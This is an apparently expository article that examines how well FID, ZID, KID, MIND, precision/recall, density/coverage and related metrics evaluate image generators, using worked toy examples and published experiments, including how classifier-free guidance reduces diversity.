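For sets of 2,000 images or more, the FID is close to 49,000 divided by the number of images in each set, so two sets of 50,000 would have an FID of about 1.

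An FID is therefore hard to interpret without a same-model baseline at the same sample size. Chen tested a diffusion model of CIFAR-10 images with only 200 images per setting. Its FID fell by about a quarter, from 173.6 with 5 sampling steps to 130.8 with 25. The real-image baseline was 121.0, so the excess over it fell by about 80%, from 52.6 to 9.8. Subtracting the baseline is only a rough correction, but it gives a much better idea of how close the model came to the real-image score.

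Sample-size bias also affects the architecture experiment of De Santi and colleagues, which used samples of 3,000 images. By the rule above, two sets of 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs would have an FID of about 16. Pictures from a single prompt vary less than pictures of ten kinds of object, so the baseline here should be lower, but the bias could still account for much of the FID of about 10 after each of the first two rounds.

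### Spreading out and collapsing get the same score

FID also doesn't distinguish too little variety from too much. Suppose a generator's features have the right mean, but are all c times as far from it as they should be. With unlimited samples, its FID is (1 − c)² times the total variance of the real images' features. A generator whose features are 10% too close to the mean therefore gets the same score as one whose features are 10% too far from it.

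Small samples make this worse by biasing the score in favour of the narrow set. Chen took 2,500 real images, shrank their features towards the mean by a factor c, and compared them with 2,500 other real images. The FID was 19.50 without shrinking and 19.43 at c = 0.9, so removing a tenth of the spread improved the score very slightly.

A short calculation shows where the tilt comes from. Let T be the total variance of each set, and F the trace of the matrix square root in the FID formula. Leaving out the tiny difference in means, the score at scale c is

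T(1 + c²) − 2cF

The best scale is F/T. It would be 1 if the two covariances were identical, but chance patterns make F smaller than T. Chance variation in the generated set raises its FID, and scaling the set down reduces that variation. Chen's two figures imply T ≈ 188 and F ≈ 178, so the lowest FID, about 19.0, occurs at a shrinkage of roughly 5%. The formula also gives 23.1 at c = 0.8 and 23.3 at c = 1.1, consistent with Chen's finding that FID is nearly equal at those two scales.

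With fewer images, FID's bias can reverse the ranking of generators. Chen compared 100 pairs of 200-image sets, one mildly collapsed and one severely, using Inception features reduced to 128 dimensions. FID gave the milder set the better score in only 27% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. It also did no better than chance, between 45% and 55%, on four distortions that Chen designed to preserve the mean and covariance, such as skewed or two-cluster features.

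FID's failure to show direction is the easier of these faults to fix, because the covariances contain that information and the formula loses it only when it reduces them to one number. Dividing the total variance of the generated features by that of the real ones helps. For BigGAN, an older image generator, Chen reports ratios between 0.76 and 0.82, so its images varied less than the photographs.

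### What FID is good at

FID was the best of the metrics Chen compared at detecting that a generator had lost whole classes. With two of CIFAR-10's ten classes missing and 200 images per set, it detected the loss in 93% of trials, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With half of the 200 classes missing from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it detected the loss in 94%. This is expected, because removing a class usually moves the mean and changes the covariance.

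These detection rates come from FID combined with a permutation test. The test pools the two sets of images, splits the pool at random into two new sets, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. If the original split scores higher than nearly all the random ones, the sets differ. The random splits have the same sample-size bias as the original, so the test accounts for it. FIDs in results tables are normally reported without this test.

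FID also did well in Chen's test of StyleGAN2, a face generator. The model's truncation setting pulls each face towards the average face. A setting of 1 has no effect, and lower values give more typical, less varied faces. Chen drew 5,000 images at each setting and compared them with 5,000 untruncated images from the same model.

| Truncation | FID | ZID score | ZID's signed readout |
|---|---|---|---|
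| 1.0 (same-model baseline) | 5.97 | 0.52 | none assigned |
| 0.9 | 6.97 | 626.6 | −22.7 |
| 0.7 | 22.13 | 135,000 | −441.0 |
| 0.5 | 57.89 | 1,410,000 | −1,215.6 |

FID ranks the four settings correctly, but the difference between 5.97 and 6.97 can be interpreted only because the table includes the baseline. Precision, a measure of fidelity covered in the next section, improved with each setting down the table as the faces became more alike.

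### A replacement with a sign

The last two columns are for ZID, the metric Chen proposes instead. ZID uses the similarity of every pair of images in the two sets. It adds up the similarities among the reference images and, separately, among the generated images, then compares each total with the value expected if the images were assigned to the two sets at random.

If the generated set is in a different part of feature space from the reference set, images in each set are closer together than expected by chance, and both totals rise. If the generated set has collapsed, its images are closer together than expected and the reference images are further apart, so the generated set's total rises and the reference set's total falls. ZID uses a weighted sum of the two totals to detect the first case and their difference to detect the second. The difference is negative when the generated set is too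 narrow and positive when it is too wide.

Older statistics keep only the sum, so a change in spread largely cancels out. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, explains this geometrically. In many dimensions, the wider set forms a thin outer shell around the narrower one. A shell in 30 dimensions has room for around 10 billion well-separated points, so a few hundred images leave it almost empty. As a result, an outer image's nearest neighbour is often in the inner set.

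ZID calculates the sum and the difference for three kinds of similarity, one of them sensitive only to very close pairs. It then combines the six results so that weak signals cannot dilute a strong one. A permutation test gives a p-value. ZID assigns a direction only when the results that show a clear change in spread agree on it.

The noise images had a ZID score of 17.2 and the held-out photographs 0.86, where a higher score means further from the reference. The results gave no direction for the noise because two of them had opposite signs. In the graded collapse test, ZID ordered all 100 pairs correctly.

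These results need independent confirmation, because Chen designed ZID, chose the distortions and ran the tests. ZID lagged behind FID on dropped classes, with detection rates of 85% and 80%. One of its three components, a statistic called RISE, ordered pairs by severity as well as the full score did, averaging 96.9% correct against 96.8%. ZID grows with the number of images, so scores are comparable only between experiments of the same size. The permutation test rejected all of BigGAN's settings and all of the diffusion model's, so a rejection helps little in choosing between generators. Chen optimised the noise against FID but not against ZID, so the tests don't show how well ZID would hold up if noise were optimised against it.

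### Other features and other distances

Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is one of the earlier proposals that each fix part of FID. It keeps the Inception features but replaces the distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity across them. MMD has an unbiased estimate, so the KID between two samples of real images averages about zero at any sample size. But KID measures similarity with a degree-three polynomial, so it depends only on averages of products of up to three features. The noise images got a KID of −0.000052, as good as the photographs' 0.0000086.

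Another approach is to replace Inception. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 paid participants whether single images were real or fake, and collected 207,000 answers on 41 generators. On all four datasets, people mistook diffusion models' images for real ones at least as often as those of any other type of model, yet FID often ranked GANs, an older type of generator, above them. This was partly because of the image regions Inception responds to. For photographs of faces, the regions that most affected the distance were mostly outside the face. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, removed the disagreement with the human judges.

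Better features don't fix the Fréchet distance's reliance on only the mean and covariance. Chen fitted a normal distribution to features of real images from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and drew artificial features from it. The artificial set got a Fréchet distance of 33.9, while real CIFAR-10 images got 76.5, where lower is better.

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2023) proposes CMMD, which replaces FID's Inception features with CLIP features and its Fréchet distance with an MMD that uses a Gaussian kernel. This MMD doesn't assume normality and is zero only when the two feature distributions are the same, so in theory it can detect differences that FID misses by comparing only means and covariances. But MMD combines all differences into one unsigned total, so it doesn't show whether the generated images vary too much or too little. It can also be weak at detecting a change in spread when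 there are many features.

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different fix, the Monge Inception Distance. This metric again treats the comparison as moving sand, but simplifies the transport problem by solving it in one dimension at a time. It picks a random direction in feature space and reduces every image to its position along that direction. It then sorts the real and the generated positions, pairs them in order, and averages the squared gaps. The final score is the average over up to 1,000 directions, multiplied by 6,144 to match FID's scale. Sorting takes little compute, and the metric needs no covariance matrix. Berthet and colleagues found that MIND could perform as well with 5,000 images as FID does with 50,000, with a calculation more than 100 times faster.

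They also attacked their own metric, MIND. They took 4,096 copies of a single image and changed the pixels, with no visible difference, to push the features towards a set of points with the right mean and covariance. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, an MMD with a Gaussian formula to 12.2%, and MIND to 31.1%. MIND fell the least, but it still lost more than two-thirds of its value even though the pictures all looked the same.

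The bird example has one feature and therefore only one direction, so MIND is the full transport cost times a constant. MIND distinguishes E from the real data, which FID cannot do, but it still scores E better than B, which generates only valid birds. MIND therefore can't replace a separate check on fidelity.

### The choice of reference photographs

Changing the features or the distance doesn't change the reference set, which also affects the score. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at eight settings, from 15 to 50 sampling steps, and scored them against six collections. With more steps, individual pictures generally scored higher on ImageReward, a network that predicts human ratings. FID improved with more steps on two collections of faces but got worse on ImageNet and on COCO and Flickr30K,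 two collections of everyday scenes. KID and a Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features also depended on the collection.

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly a collection's images cluster in feature space, which accounts for 71% of the variation in FID's trend. That figure is fragile because it rests on only six collections. By their measure, COCO is slightly more tightly clustered than MJHQ-30K, for which the trend was more favourable. Whatever the explanation, the same change to the same generator can improve or worsen FID, depending on which photographs the researchers chose.

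Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, investigated the rise in FID on COCO. They split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the total. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. They compared that direction with concepts CLIP could recognise, and it mostly matched how simple the composition is, ranging from cluttered scenes to a single clean subject. Stable Diffusion's pictures were simpler than COCO's and became more so with more steps. This direction accounted for two-thirds of the increase in FID.

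FID was partly right about COCO, because the extra steps made better pictures that were less like COCO's cluttered scenes, which is a loss if the goal is a faithful copy of COCO. Lee and Kim's method also partly shows whether generated images vary more or less than real ones, which FID does not. Along the second-largest direction, which mixes brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. Along the third, mostly food, they had 1.16 times as much. Because the method uses only means and covariances, it cannot detect differences that don't affect them.

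### Training on the distance itself

In 2026 several groups trained real generators in a similar way to Generator E, to match a mean and a covariance, but with millions of numbers instead of two. This had been difficult because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, far too many to use in each training step. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping running averages of the feature statistics over many steps and adjusting the generator only through the newest 1,024 images. The method fine-tuned generators that were already trained, using the mean and covariance of the real photographs but not the photographs themselves.

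Yang and colleagues' best generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, against 1.68 for 50,000 real validation photographs. In a blind comparison with 2,929 votes from 17 people, voters preferred the fine-tuned models' images to those of the original models, but preferred real photographs to the best model's images. Unlike Chen's noise, these pictures got better, probably because training began with a good generator and changed it gently. When Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate a hundredfold and optimised Inception-based scores aggressively, the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours but still reached an FID of 2.09.

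Yang and colleagues also trained the same generator on different features. The version trained on Inception features had the lowest FID, 0.81, but did not make the best-looking pictures. Versions trained on features from newer networks had better object structure, with FIDs as high as 7.71. Yang and colleagues therefore propose dividing a generator's Fréchet distance by that of real validation photographs in the same feature space, then averaging this ratio over six networks, including Inception, DINOv2 and CLIP. Validation photographs score exactly 1, and their best model at the same image size scored 1.89. Training on Inception features alone could make the ratio worse. For one small generator, the ratio rose from 15.65 to 22.48 while FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76. They acknowledge that all six distances still use only means and covariances.

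The method has already spread to medicine. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall (2026) used it to fine-tune generators that turn outlines of anatomical regions into images. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *AdvFD*. They froze a generator and trained a noise pattern, added to its images, only to lower FID. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible. They also tracked a generator during ordinary training on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its distance in those features fell by 29.4%, while its distance in CLIP features, which were not used in training, rose by 8.5%.

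The proposed remedy is to keep training the feature network alongside the generator. The network learns features that make the real and generated sets look as different as possible, while the generator is trained to reduce that difference. A rescaling step stops the network from increasing the distance just by making its features larger. On two generators, this method improved the average ratio by 32% to 41% compared with fixed features alone. The comparison still uses only means and covariances, but when the generator exploits a difference that the current features miss, the network can learn features in which that difference shifts the mean.

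## Precision, recall, density and coverage put through simple tests

FID and most of its replacements combine fidelity and diversity in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision, the fidelity score, is the share of generated images that fall within the support of the real data. Recall, the diversity score, is the share of real images that fall within the support of the generator. In the bird example, generator C makes only perched birds, so it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9.

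Nobody knows the exact support of a collection of photographs, so one has to estimate it from samples. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, describe the usual method, which dates from 2019. Around each real image, draw a ball in feature space that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. Together, these balls stand in for the support of the real data. Balls of the same kind around the generated images stand in for the support of the generator. With N real images X and M generated images Y, the scores are

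precision = (1/M) Σ 1[Y_j is in the ball of at least one real image]

recall = (1/N) Σ 1[X_i is in the ball of at least one generated image]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

### Five photographs and their balls

Suppose images have a single feature, so a ball is an interval on a line. Five real photographs have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the one at 10 shows a rare kind of subject. A generator makes four images, at 1.5, 2.5, 6 and 15. With k = 1, each ball's radius is the distance from its image to the nearest neighbour.

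| Real photograph | Its ball | Generated images inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 to 17 | 6 and 15 |

The images at 6 and 15 are not close to any photograph, but both fall in the wide ball around the rare photograph, so precision is 1. Without that photograph, precision would be 0.5.

Recall has the same weakness in reverse. The generated image at 15 is 9 away from the nearest other generated image, so its ball runs from 6 to 24 and includes the photograph at 10. Recall is 0.8, because only the photograph at 0 lies outside every generated ball. The rare kind counts as reproduced, although the generator has made nothing like it. A few bad images far from everything else can therefore raise recall, mostly by making rare photographs count as reproduced.

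Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements:

Density = (1/kM) Σ (number of real images' balls that contain Y_j)

Coverage = (1/N) Σ 1[the ball of X_i contains at least one generated image]

Density counts how many real images' balls contain a generated image, so the ball around one odd photograph adds only 1/k to that generated image's score. Coverage, unlike recall, uses only balls around real images, so an isolated generated image has no ball of its own.

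In the example, Density is 1.5 and Coverage is 0.8. Density has no upper limit, so generated images in crowded regions can offset bad ones elsewhere. If we remove the rare photograph at 10, two of the four generated images lie outside every ball, but Density is still 1. With that photograph included, Coverage counts it as covered because the generated images at 6 and 15 fall inside its ball. Photographs in low-density regions have the widest balls, so Coverage is most lenient for rare images.

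Density and Coverage both have a known expected value for a perfect generator, one whose images follow the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose we rank all the other images, real and generated, by their distance from one real image. That image's ball contains no generated image only if its k nearest neighbours are all real. With equal numbers of real and generated images, each neighbour is real about half the time, so the expected Coverage is close to 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.969 at k = 5. A similar argument gives an expected Density of exactly 1. Neither value depends on the shape of the data or the number of dimensions.

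Precision and recall have no such formula. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) compared two samples of 10,000 points from the same 32-dimensional normal distribution. Density and coverage were both 0.96, but precision was 0.77 and recall 0.78.

### Scores for the five toy generators

The ranking argument also works for a generator that gets the proportions wrong. Suppose a region holds a share a of the real images and a share b of the generated ones, and the two sets are equally large. If the images within the region otherwise match, the expected Coverage there is about

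1 − (a/(a + b))^k

The scores below are for the five bird generators, with large samples and k = 5. Each pose varies very slightly, so no two images are identical.

| Generator | Output | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% perched, 10% in flight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 50% of each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C | perched only | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.88 |
| D | in flight only | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
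| E | normal curve | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

E has perfect recall because its samples spread along the whole line, so their balls cover both poses. E correctly ranks last on the other three scores.

Precision, recall and Density do not distinguish A from B, although B makes flying birds five times as often. Once a generator has reached a region, these scores don't depend on how much probability it puts there. Coverage falls if the generator puts too little probability in a region, but barely rises if it puts in too much. B's Coverage is lower than A's only because B makes fewer perched birds, which leaves some perched photographs without a generated neighbour. B's Coverage is therefore almost the same as that of C, which has lost the rare kind.

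Smaller regions affect Coverage even less. Coverage falls by about 0.009 if a generator loses a region that holds 1% of the data, and by about 0.001 if it makes those images half as often as it should. With 1,000 images in each set, chance alone moves Coverage by roughly 0.005 or more. A single Coverage score can therefore look good even when a rare kind of image has disappeared.

### Thirty verdicts on each metric

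Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, asked whether any current metric of this type is reliable and listed six requirements. A metric should serve a clear purpose, such as giving interpretable information about how the generated data differ from the real data. It should have few settings to choose, need no more data than users have (here, 1,000 points), and have clear lower and upper bounds. It should be unaffected by harmless changes, such as different units of measurement, and quick enough to compute.

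They tested six pairs of metrics. Besides precision and recall, and Density and Coverage, these included

- integrated α-precision and β-recall, which use one large sphere in place of many small balls and check whether a sphere that holds a given share of one set also accounts for that share of the other;
- precision cover and recall cover, which require several images in a ball, because a region with very little probability should not count;
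- probabilistic precision and recall, which replace the yes-or-no question with a probability that falls with distance from the centre of the ball;
- symmetric precision and recall, a repair for the sphere problem described below.

The fifteen checks use artificial data, so the right answer is known. In the simplest, the real data come from a normal distribution and the generated data come from the same distribution with its mean shifted along every axis. Another check adds one outlier to either the real or the generated data. In the mode-dropping checks, the real data form ten clusters and the generator loses nine of them, either one at a time or by thinning all nine together. In another check, the generated data start with one of five real clusters, gain the other four, and then gain five that the real data lack.

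A program grades the results, averaged over ten runs. The purpose criterion requires a score to have the right general shape. In the shifted-mean check, for instance, it must peak where the two distributions coincide, at least 0.2 above its value at either end. The bounds criterion also requires it to come within 0.05 of 0 at the ends and of 1 at the peak, in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Each metric receives 30 verdicts, of which 14 concern purpose and 13 concern bounds. The table shows how many each metric passed.

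| Pair | Fidelity metric: purpose, bounds, all | Diversity metric: purpose, bounds, all |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8, 2, 11 | 5, 4, 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 8, 8, 18 | 5, 7, 13 |
| α-precision and β-recall | 6, 3, 11 | 5, 3, 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 4, 5, 10 | 4, 8, 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5, 4, 10 | 5, 3, 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9, 2, 13 | 7, 2, 10 |

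Density passes the most checks, but the totals don't rank the metrics, because one failure may matter more to a user than five others. All twelve metrics pass the shifted-mean check by design. Many have problems with their bounds. For example, in 64 dimensions, integrated α-precision gives even a perfect copy only about 0.5, a value that indicates poor data in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these metrics can help rank generators but can't show whether a generator is good.

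For rare images, the mode-dropping checks matter most. Recall passes by design when clusters disappear one at a time, but fails when all nine thin out together. When the thinning is 95% complete, each of these clusters has only a twentieth of its proper share, and a diversity score must have fallen by at least 0.1 to pass. Recall falls by less than that, probably because the few remaining points are far apart and so have large balls that still cover the clusters. Coverage passes, and by the formula above it should have fallen to about 0.3 at that stage.

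A generator that spreads too widely is harder to judge. One could say that it covers the real data completely, or that it covers the common images too thinly. This is the same choice as between spreading over everything valid and copying the data's proportions. Räisä and colleagues accept either answer, as long as a metric gives it consistently. When the generated normal distribution becomes wider than the real one, recall and probabilistic recall stay high, and β-recall falls. The other three diversity metrics fail the purpose criterion.

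Every metric fails to detect one large difference among many irrelevant features. In the test, two normal distributions differ by six standard deviations in one feature and match in up to 1,000 others. With 1,000 matching features, two points from the same distribution are typically 44.7 apart and two points from different distributions 45.1, so each point's nearest neighbours are a nearly random mixture from both distributions. A rare kind of image that differs from common ones in only a few of 2,048 features could go unnoticed for the same reason.

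Distance also explains why all twelve fail when the data fill two overlapping cubes with sides of length 1. The cubes share a fifth of their volume, so the scores should be 0.2. In 64 dimensions, shifting one cube by a distance of only 0.2 can make the overlap that small. Two random points in the same cube are about 3.3 apart, so the balls are far too large for the metrics to detect the shift.

### Two spheres that never touch

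Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, found that precision and recall can fail in high dimensions. In their test, real points lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and generated points lie on the surface of a sphere with the same centre and radius r. The surfaces don't meet unless r = 1, so precision and recall should both be close to 0 when r is clearly different from 1. This holds in two dimensions, but in many dimensions precision is close to 1 when the generated sphere is smaller and close to 0 when it is larger, while recall does the opposite.

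This happens because two random directions in high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two real points on the unit sphere are therefore about √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart, and with a practical number of samples even the nearest neighbours are not much closer. So the ball around each real point has a radius of about 1.41, large enough to reach past the centre of the sphere.

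A generated point at radius r is nearly perpendicular to the real points too, so its distance from each is about √(1 + r²). If r is 0.5, that distance is 1.12 and the point lies inside nearly every real ball. If r is 1.5, the distance is 1.80 and the point lies outside all of them. The switch happens at r = 1, where the distance is 1.41, about the radius of the real balls.

Coverage uses the same real balls as precision, so it is also high for the smaller sphere. Recall uses balls around the generated points, with a radius of about 1.41r. These reach the real points only if √(1 + r²) is less than 1.41r, which requires r to be greater than 1. Density fails badly on the smaller sphere, where each generated point can lie in all 1,000 real balls. Dividing by k = 5 gives 200, and Räisä and colleagues observed values of around 200.

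Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proved that, as the number of dimensions grows, precision tends to 1 for a generator that fills the inside of the sphere and to 0 for one that stays outside. The proof assumes the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially with dimension. With unlimited samples, the balls would shrink onto the surface and precision would be 0 for both generators. They saw the same asymmetry with cubes and normal distributions, and conjectured that it holds for the boundaries of other shapes.

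They propose symmetric versions of precision and recall, which measure each in both directions and keep the lower score. Symmetric precision is the smaller of ordinary precision and the share of generated images whose own balls contain a real image. Symmetric recall is the smaller of recall and coverage. Symmetric recall is the only diversity metric that passes the sphere check, and symmetric precision is the only fidelity metric that passes both the purpose and bounds checks.

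The effect also seems to matter for photographs. For 50,000 faces from a diffusion model, Salvy and colleagues calculated a precision of 0.74 and a symmetric precision of 0.33. But symmetric precision can also be low simply because a generator makes valid images too often. Generator D makes only good pictures of birds in flight, but most of its balls contain no real image, and its symmetric precision is about 0.38. The metric fails both mode-dropping checks for the same reason, although every generated point in them is valid.

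### Objections to the checks

Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the artificial data are too simple. They reply that simple data isolate one fault at a time, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on more complicated data. This is reasonable, although a metric could fail a check whose geometry never arises in real features. The second objection is that particular checks are irrelevant or badly designed. They reply that one would have to discard many checks before any metric passed nearly all the rest. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They accept this, but users need to know which faults the metric has.

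Some of the verdicts are less certain than the tables suggest. When Salvy and colleagues reran the original code, seven verdicts for the older metrics changed. They traced this to the random seeds, which depend on a Python function whose results differ between sessions. Their new coverage metric narrowly failed two checks, scoring 0.947 and 0.941 against a pass mark of 0.95. Such near misses do not affect the main conclusion, because most metrics fail a dozen or more checks.

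### Limiting what one image can contribute

Salvy and colleagues show that a few rare photographs can distort Density. RESFLOW, a generator trained on CIFAR-10's tiny images, had a Density of 2.47. Of the 50,000 balls around real images, 48,373 contained no generated images, while four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four balls were around photographs of a very grey ship, a camouflaged cat, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand.

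Clipped Density caps each ball's radius at the median radius and each generated image's contribution at 1. It then divides the result by the score that real images get when compared with one another, and caps the quotient at 1. RESFLOW's score becomes 0.00. In the example with five photographs, the ball around 10 shrinks to cover only 9 to 11, the images at 6 and 15 no longer count, and the score before division is 0.5.

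The smaller balls create a new difficulty for rare images. Suppose that birds in flight vary as much as perched ones but are nine times less common. A ball of median size then contains about a ninth as many photographs around a flying bird as around a perched one, so a good generated picture of a flying bird gets about a ninth of full credit. A low Clipped Density score can therefore mean either that a generator makes bad images or that it makes good ones in a low-density region. Salvy and colleagues acknowledge a related effect, in which the score before the cap can exceed 1 if a generator avoids low-density regions, as happened with strong guidance on ImageNet.

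Clipped Coverage keeps the full-sized balls but counts how many generated images each one contains. A real image gets full credit if its ball holds at least k of them and partial credit if it holds fewer. Salvy and colleagues worked out the expected score when a share x of the generated images is bad, and rescaled the metric so that this score is 1 − x. When they replaced more and more CIFAR-10 images with noise, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage metric they tested whose score fell in a straight line.

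A score of 0.4 is meant to be equivalent to a set with 40% good images and 60% bad. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of faces, the best generators reached only about 0.4. The score is better read as a distance from the real set in DINOv2's feature space than as a literal share of good images, since people often cannot tell the best generators' images from photographs. On three of four datasets, both metrics correlated above 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones.

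Clipped Density passes 19 of the 30 checks by Räisä and colleagues and Clipped Coverage passes 14, so the gain over Density and Coverage is small. Salvy and colleagues dispute one check, which requires a diversity score to stay near 1 when a generator adds invented clusters while making the same number of images. Clipped Coverage falls in this case because the generator makes fewer images from the real clusters. The disagreement is again about whether diversity means covering all kinds of real images or matching their proportions.

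In the toy generators, Clipped Coverage depends heavily on proportions. B, which makes both poses equally often, scores about 0.62, while C, which never makes a bird in flight, scores 0.90. This ranking is right if the goal is to copy the data, but backwards if the goal is exploration.

Salvy and colleagues also tested the loss of a rare class. They used eight classes of CIFAR-10, with 20,000 images in each set, and added pictures of trucks to the real set only. Clipped Coverage fell steadily as the number of trucks rose to about 25, or 0.125% of the set. But a loss that small can lower the score by only a few thousandths, and they put the standard deviation of the score at just under 0.01 with 50,000 ImageNet images. The fall is visible when nothing else changes, but chance differences between two separately trained generators would hide it.

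### Pairing images one to one

*CADMA* (2026) addresses another weakness of Coverage, which is that one generated image can cover many photographs if it lies in all their balls. The method pairs each photograph with at most one generated image from inside its ball, and uses each generated image at most once. A standard algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs, and the coverage score is that number divided by the number of photographs.

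The pairing also gives two scores for what went wrong. The "mode dropping" score is the share of photographs that have generated images in their balls but no partner, because there are too few generated images to pair with them all. The "mode collapse" score is the number of generated images that lie in some ball but have no partner, divided by the number of photographs. These names have narrower meanings than usual. Generator C has lost every bird in flight, but its mode-dropping score is 0 because those photographs have no generated images in their balls. The loss appears only in its coverage score of 0.9. B has a coverage score of 0.6 and scores 0.4 for both mode dropping and mode collapse, so this metric also places B below C.

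*CADMA* compares its new metric with eight older ones on artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 images, in tests where the correct score falls in a straight line. The new metric's average error was 0.027, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, 0.209 for Coverage and 0.213 for recall. Its advantage over Clipped Coverage is modest, and Clipped Coverage did slightly better on one of the four tests. The pairing adds about 1% to the computing time.

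The separate scores are more useful than the small gain in accuracy. On ImageNet, strong guidance raised the coverage of the diffusion model DiT-XL-2 from 0.786 to 0.826, which on its own suggests that the model covered more of the data. But the mode-collapse score also rose, from 0.042 to 0.145, a sign that the images were crowding together. The test had only 25 photographs in each category, and each ball reached the 20th nearest neighbour, so a single ball could take in most of a category. Coverage would therefore hardly fall if the model made only the most typical pictures in that category.

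The method can also list the photographs that contribute to each score. For StyleGAN-XL trained on CIFAR-10, the surplus images included many red cars. Old-fashioned aircraft and roosters had no generated images near them, and aircraft shaped like bats had too few. Such a list can be more useful for finding missing rare kinds than a small difference in coverage scores, provided that the feature network separates those kinds from the common ones.

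## Turning up guidance: higher CLIP scores, fewer kinds of image

A generator can lose rare kinds of image without further training if the user raises the guidance scale, the setting that pushes each picture harder towards its class or prompt. This makes guidance convenient for experiments, because changing one number moves the same model's output from varied pictures with many mistakes to cleaner pictures that look alike.

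### Two predictions at every step

The standard method is classifier-free guidance. At each denoising step the network makes two predictions from the same noisy picture, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The sampler combines them:

guided = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

When the guidance scale w is 1, the formula reduces to the prediction with the prompt, which is ordinary sampling. At larger values, the sampler moves the prediction w times as far in the direction the prompt changed it. Some papers, including *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), use a scale that is one lower, so ordinary sampling is 0.

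The network's predictions stand in for gradients of log probability densities, so adding and subtracting them roughly amounts to multiplying and dividing the probability densities themselves. The guided model therefore samples approximately from

p(x) × p(c|x)^w

rescaled to sum to 1. Here p(x) is the distribution without a prompt, and p(c|x) is the probability that picture x belongs with prompt c.

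Suppose the prompt "a bird" has probability 0.9 given a picture of a perched bird and 0.6 given a picture of a bird in flight, which is often a small dark shape in the sky. At w = 1, 10% of the model's birds are in flight. Each further unit of guidance multiplies the odds in favour of perched birds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the share in flight falls to 6.9% at w = 2, 3.2% at w = 4 and 0.6% at w = 8. If both poses fitted the prompt equally well, their shares would not change, however rare one of them was. But the prompt probably often has a lower probability given rare renderings, since the network was trained on fewer examples of them with that prompt.

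The real sampler also crowds its images together, an effect the formula leaves out. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a simplified case exactly. Its model without a prompt is a single normal distribution, and its model with a prompt is a mixture of several, all centred at the same distance from the middle of the first. Guidance multiplies each centre's offset from that middle by w, which exaggerates the features typical of the prompt, and it also multiplies the variance by w. To produce this enlarged distribution, the sampler would have to start from noise with w times the usual variance. It starts from ordinary noise, so the finished images crowd towards the one it would make if it started from all zeros.

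In one dimension, the effect is easy to calculate because the sampler keeps points in order. At w = 4, 95% of the samples land in the middle 67% of the enlarged distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues show that this crowding has a limit. In large image models, they found both the exaggerated features and limited crowding.

*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) measured p(c|x), the probability a classifier gives to the intended class c for a picture x, on a toy mixture and on a pre-trained image model. At every guidance scale, some pictures scored lower than they did without guidance, but the average of 1/p(c|x) fell. Pictures with very low p(c|x) dominate that average. Failed pictures and unusual good ones can both have a low p(c|x), so guidance makes both less common. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises a related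 theoretical result that, for normal distributions, guidance raises the classifier's confidence and lowers the entropy of the output.

### The same FID for opposite faults

In *What FID Hides*, Chen varied the guidance of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that generates ImageNet pictures by class. At each setting, Chen compared 500 generated pictures from each of six classes with 500 photographs of the same class. The table averages the results across classes. Its last column gives the direction of the generated set's spread according to ZID, Chen's own metric.

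| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | Spread compared with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.9 | 0.57 | 0.75 | too wide in all six classes |
| 2 | 46.8 | 0.82 | 0.55 | too narrow in all six |
| 4 | 67.3 | 0.84 | 0.25 | too narrow in all six |
| 8 | 83.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | too narrow in all six |

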